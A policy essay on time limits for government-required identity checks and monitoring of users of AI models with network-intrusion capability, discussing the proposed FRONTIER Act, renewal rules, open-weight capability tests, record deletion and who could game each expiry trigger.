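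*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive US think tank, proposes letting the executive restrict AI models temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. An override is a weaker check than a renewal vote because the restriction continues if Congress does nothing. The president could also veto the override, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to pass it.

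If a duty ends by default, it can lapse by accident even when it is useful, as happened with the US chemical-security programme. An early request for renewal reduces this risk. To renew a temporary order barring a company from US exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security must file a written request at least 20 days before the order expires, according to its *URAL Airlines JSC TDO Renewal Order*. The request should explain why renewal is necessary, including any changed circumstances. Twenty days would be too short for a legislature, but a report three months before the deadline would give it time to vote.

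### How many renewals?

BIS originally proposed a three-year maximum for 0Y521 controls. Some companies and other commenters thought this was too long, but the final rule weakened the limit. The head of BIS can extend a control beyond three years by finding that this serves national security or foreign policy, so the agency that imposes the control also decides whether the limit applies.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, so an order could last for years. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts, which is much better than a formality, but the Secretary would be reviewing their own order.

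A cap on renewals would eventually force officials to seek a new law, so an agency could not make a temporary duty permanent without a legislative vote. A later legislature could still impose another duty.

### How should the duty end?

When a duty ends, companies should stop new checks, tell users, finish pending appeals and then delete the records. The privacy rules should outlast the duty, as they did for Australia's COVIDSafe app, and stay in force until deletion is complete.

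The review could cause identity records to be kept past their deletion deadline. The FRONTIER Act would require both the developer and its verification organisation to keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years. If those materials included passport scans, copies would remain long after the developer was due to delete the originals. Reviewers should inspect such records on the developer's systems and take away only totals and anonymised notes.

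Appeals, police investigations and lawsuits will still require some records. Each exception to the expiry rules should be for a specific, named case and end when that case does. An exception for "security purposes" would be too vague, because a company could claim that every old record might help it recognise a future attacker.

### An illustrative rule

The following rule would cover one capability, breaking into well-defended computer networks. The time limits are choices that lawmakers could adjust.

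1. Companies must identify the people and organisations that use a closed model with this capability, and monitor that use. The duty does not cover anyone else.
2. The duty ends 12 months after it takes effect.
3. An independent reviewer publishes a report at month 9.
4. Lawmakers can renew the duty once, by a recorded vote, for at most six months.
5. The duty ends early if a public testing body confirms that an open-weight model matches the capability. The body has 30 days to test each plausible candidate.
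6. Companies and their contractors delete the identity and monitoring records collected under the duty within 90 days of its end, except for records needed in a specific open case.

### If an open-weight model catches up at month 5

If the testing body confirms the match by month 6, the duty ends and companies delete the records by month 9. The reviewer's report is also due at month 9, when much of the evidence would be gone, so it should be due at month 8 if the duty ends early. Lawmakers would still want the report because the next dangerous capability may raise the same questions.

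Even this quick response comes two and a half months late under the earlier cost-and-benefit model, in which a duty with a five-month lag stops being worthwhile after three and a half months. Testing accounts for one month of the delay.

A hasty test could also end the duty by mistake. Suppose the body sets 40 private tasks and declares a match if the open-weight model solves at least 24. A model that can solve only half of such tasks would still have about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If its developer could demand five tests with new tasks each time, the chance of passing at least once would be 51%. Combining the five tests into one test of 200 tasks, with the same 60% pass mark, would reduce the chance to about 0.3%.

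The body also has to decide what counts as a match. If a downloaded model succeeds only with $1 million of computing power, an ordinary criminal gang has not gained the capability. But attackers can retrain an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the body should do the same before testing it.

The FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether the grounds for an order end once an open-weight model can match the capabilities that prompted it. The Act counts help with a cyberweapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available", which might exclude anything a free model can do. But its separate exclusion for information that people can get elsewhere does not apply if the source is another AI model of this general kind. A company and the government could therefore disagree about whether an order still had grounds, and the law should settle the question before such a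 dispute arises.

### If the evidence is inconclusive at month 9

The reviewer finds that the companies refused some suspicious applicants, but the reviewer cannot tell whether the checks prevented any attacks. Under the rule, the duty ends at month 12 unless lawmakers vote to renew it. They should renew it only if the reviewer can name a test that would finish within six more months.

Such a test might compare two kinds of identity check. Suppose a company has 50,000 users of the restricted capability and randomly gives half of them a stricter check. If one user in 500 is malicious under the ordinary check, the company would expect 50 malicious users in that group. If the stricter check halved that number, the other group would have 25. The difference between the groups would typically vary by about nine through chance, so a gap of 25 would be fairly convincing evidence that the stricter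 check worked, provided monitoring found all the malicious users.

With only 5,000 users, the company would expect five malicious users in one group and two or three in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Another six months of data would help little if the same people were still using the capability. Small programmes may therefore never produce convincing statistics. Lawmakers would then have to rely on individual cases and tests with forged documents.

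Companies that dislike the duty have a reason to keep poor records if it expires by default, and an agency that wants to keep the duty has the same reason if it renews by default. The law should therefore punish missing data directly. The FRONTIER Act would fine the largest developers up to $1 million a day for refusing to give a verification organisation access.

### If a serious new danger appears at month 11

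Suppose that one month before the duty expires, a company announces a model that can break into networks that earlier models could not. The month-9 report would then be out of date. The reviewer should publish an update within days, but lawmakers may not be able to vote in time.

Extending the old duty to cover the new danger would also prolong checks on people who use only the older capability. The old duty should end on schedule unless lawmakers renew it on its own merits, and a separate emergency power should cover the new model.

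The FRONTIER Act contains such a power. An order could restrict access for particular categories of people, so it could limit a model to verified users. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, followed by a final order for 90. Together, the two orders would give lawmakers about four and a half months to debate a new 12-month duty. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The company could ask for the order to be lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

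These safeguards would have made the June order against Anthropic easier to challenge, but the end date would not have shortened it, because Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, within the first 45 days. Courts also generally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had replaced it with a final one, so a company might have to rely on a hearing run by the same department.

The power covers only dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would be the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as the threat from foreign military intelligence that Commerce cited in June. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever legal authority the government uses, which would close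 this loophole.

If the new duty covers some of the same users, companies should not have to collect their passports again. With a user's consent, a company could carry over the result of the earlier check and still delete the documents on time.

### Who could game each trigger?

| Trigger | Who could game it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight match | A developer that trains its model on leaked test tasks; a closed-model company that disputes a real match because it profits from selling scarce access | Private tasks, a published pass mark and a limit on repeat tests |
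| The month-9 report | A company that hides wrongful refusals; an agency that withholds evidence that the checks failed | Access to both sides' records, penalties for missing data |
| The renewal vote | Party leaders who attach the renewal to a budget that members cannot afford to reject | A separate recorded vote, though lawmakers could waive this requirement |
| A new danger | Officials who present an old capability as new; a company that exaggerates the danger of a rival's model | A published test result, and no second provisional order without materially different facts |
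| An open case | A company or police force that opens hundreds of cases just before the deletion deadline | A reason for each case, checked by the reviewer |

The month-12 date is the hardest to manipulate because nobody has to interpret it. A company could still avoid the duty by releasing a more capable model just after the duty ended. Separate duties for each capability would not prevent this unless officials could act quickly on the new model.

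### Could voluntary checks have limits too?

OpenAI or Anthropic could decide in advance when to end its own checks. For example, it could promise to stop requiring ID for a hacking capability once an open-weight model matched that capability. But the company could change its mind, so the promise needs outside enforcement.

The FRONTIER Act offers a partial model. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it at least once a year. They would have 30 days to publish a justification for any material change, and an independent auditor would check their compliance every year. If a company included its identity checks and their end dates in the framework, it could be fined for breaking those commitments.

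But enforcing only what companies choose to promise may lead them to promise less. For example, a company could avoid being held to an end date for its ID checks by never announcing one. Weil and colleagues similarly argue that if the law protects only whistleblowers who report breaches of company policy, companies have a reason to write weaker policies.

Lawmakers could instead require every large AI company that asks for ID to publish the purpose of the check, a review date and a deletion period. The company would choose the date and the period within legal limits. If it did not publish a fresh justification by the review date, it would have to stop the check. Voluntary checks would then end by default, as under the illustrative rule, but without requiring a vote in the legislature.

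Checks meant to stop fraud need different rules from checks on a dangerous capability. A reseller that copied Claude's answers through thousands of fake accounts could return as soon as Anthropic stopped checking, however capable open-weight models had become by then. An annual review and a firm deadline for deleting the data would therefore suit fraud checks better than a fixed end date. The company should still have to state which kind of check it is making, because otherwise it could label every ID check as fraud prevention and avoid the end date.
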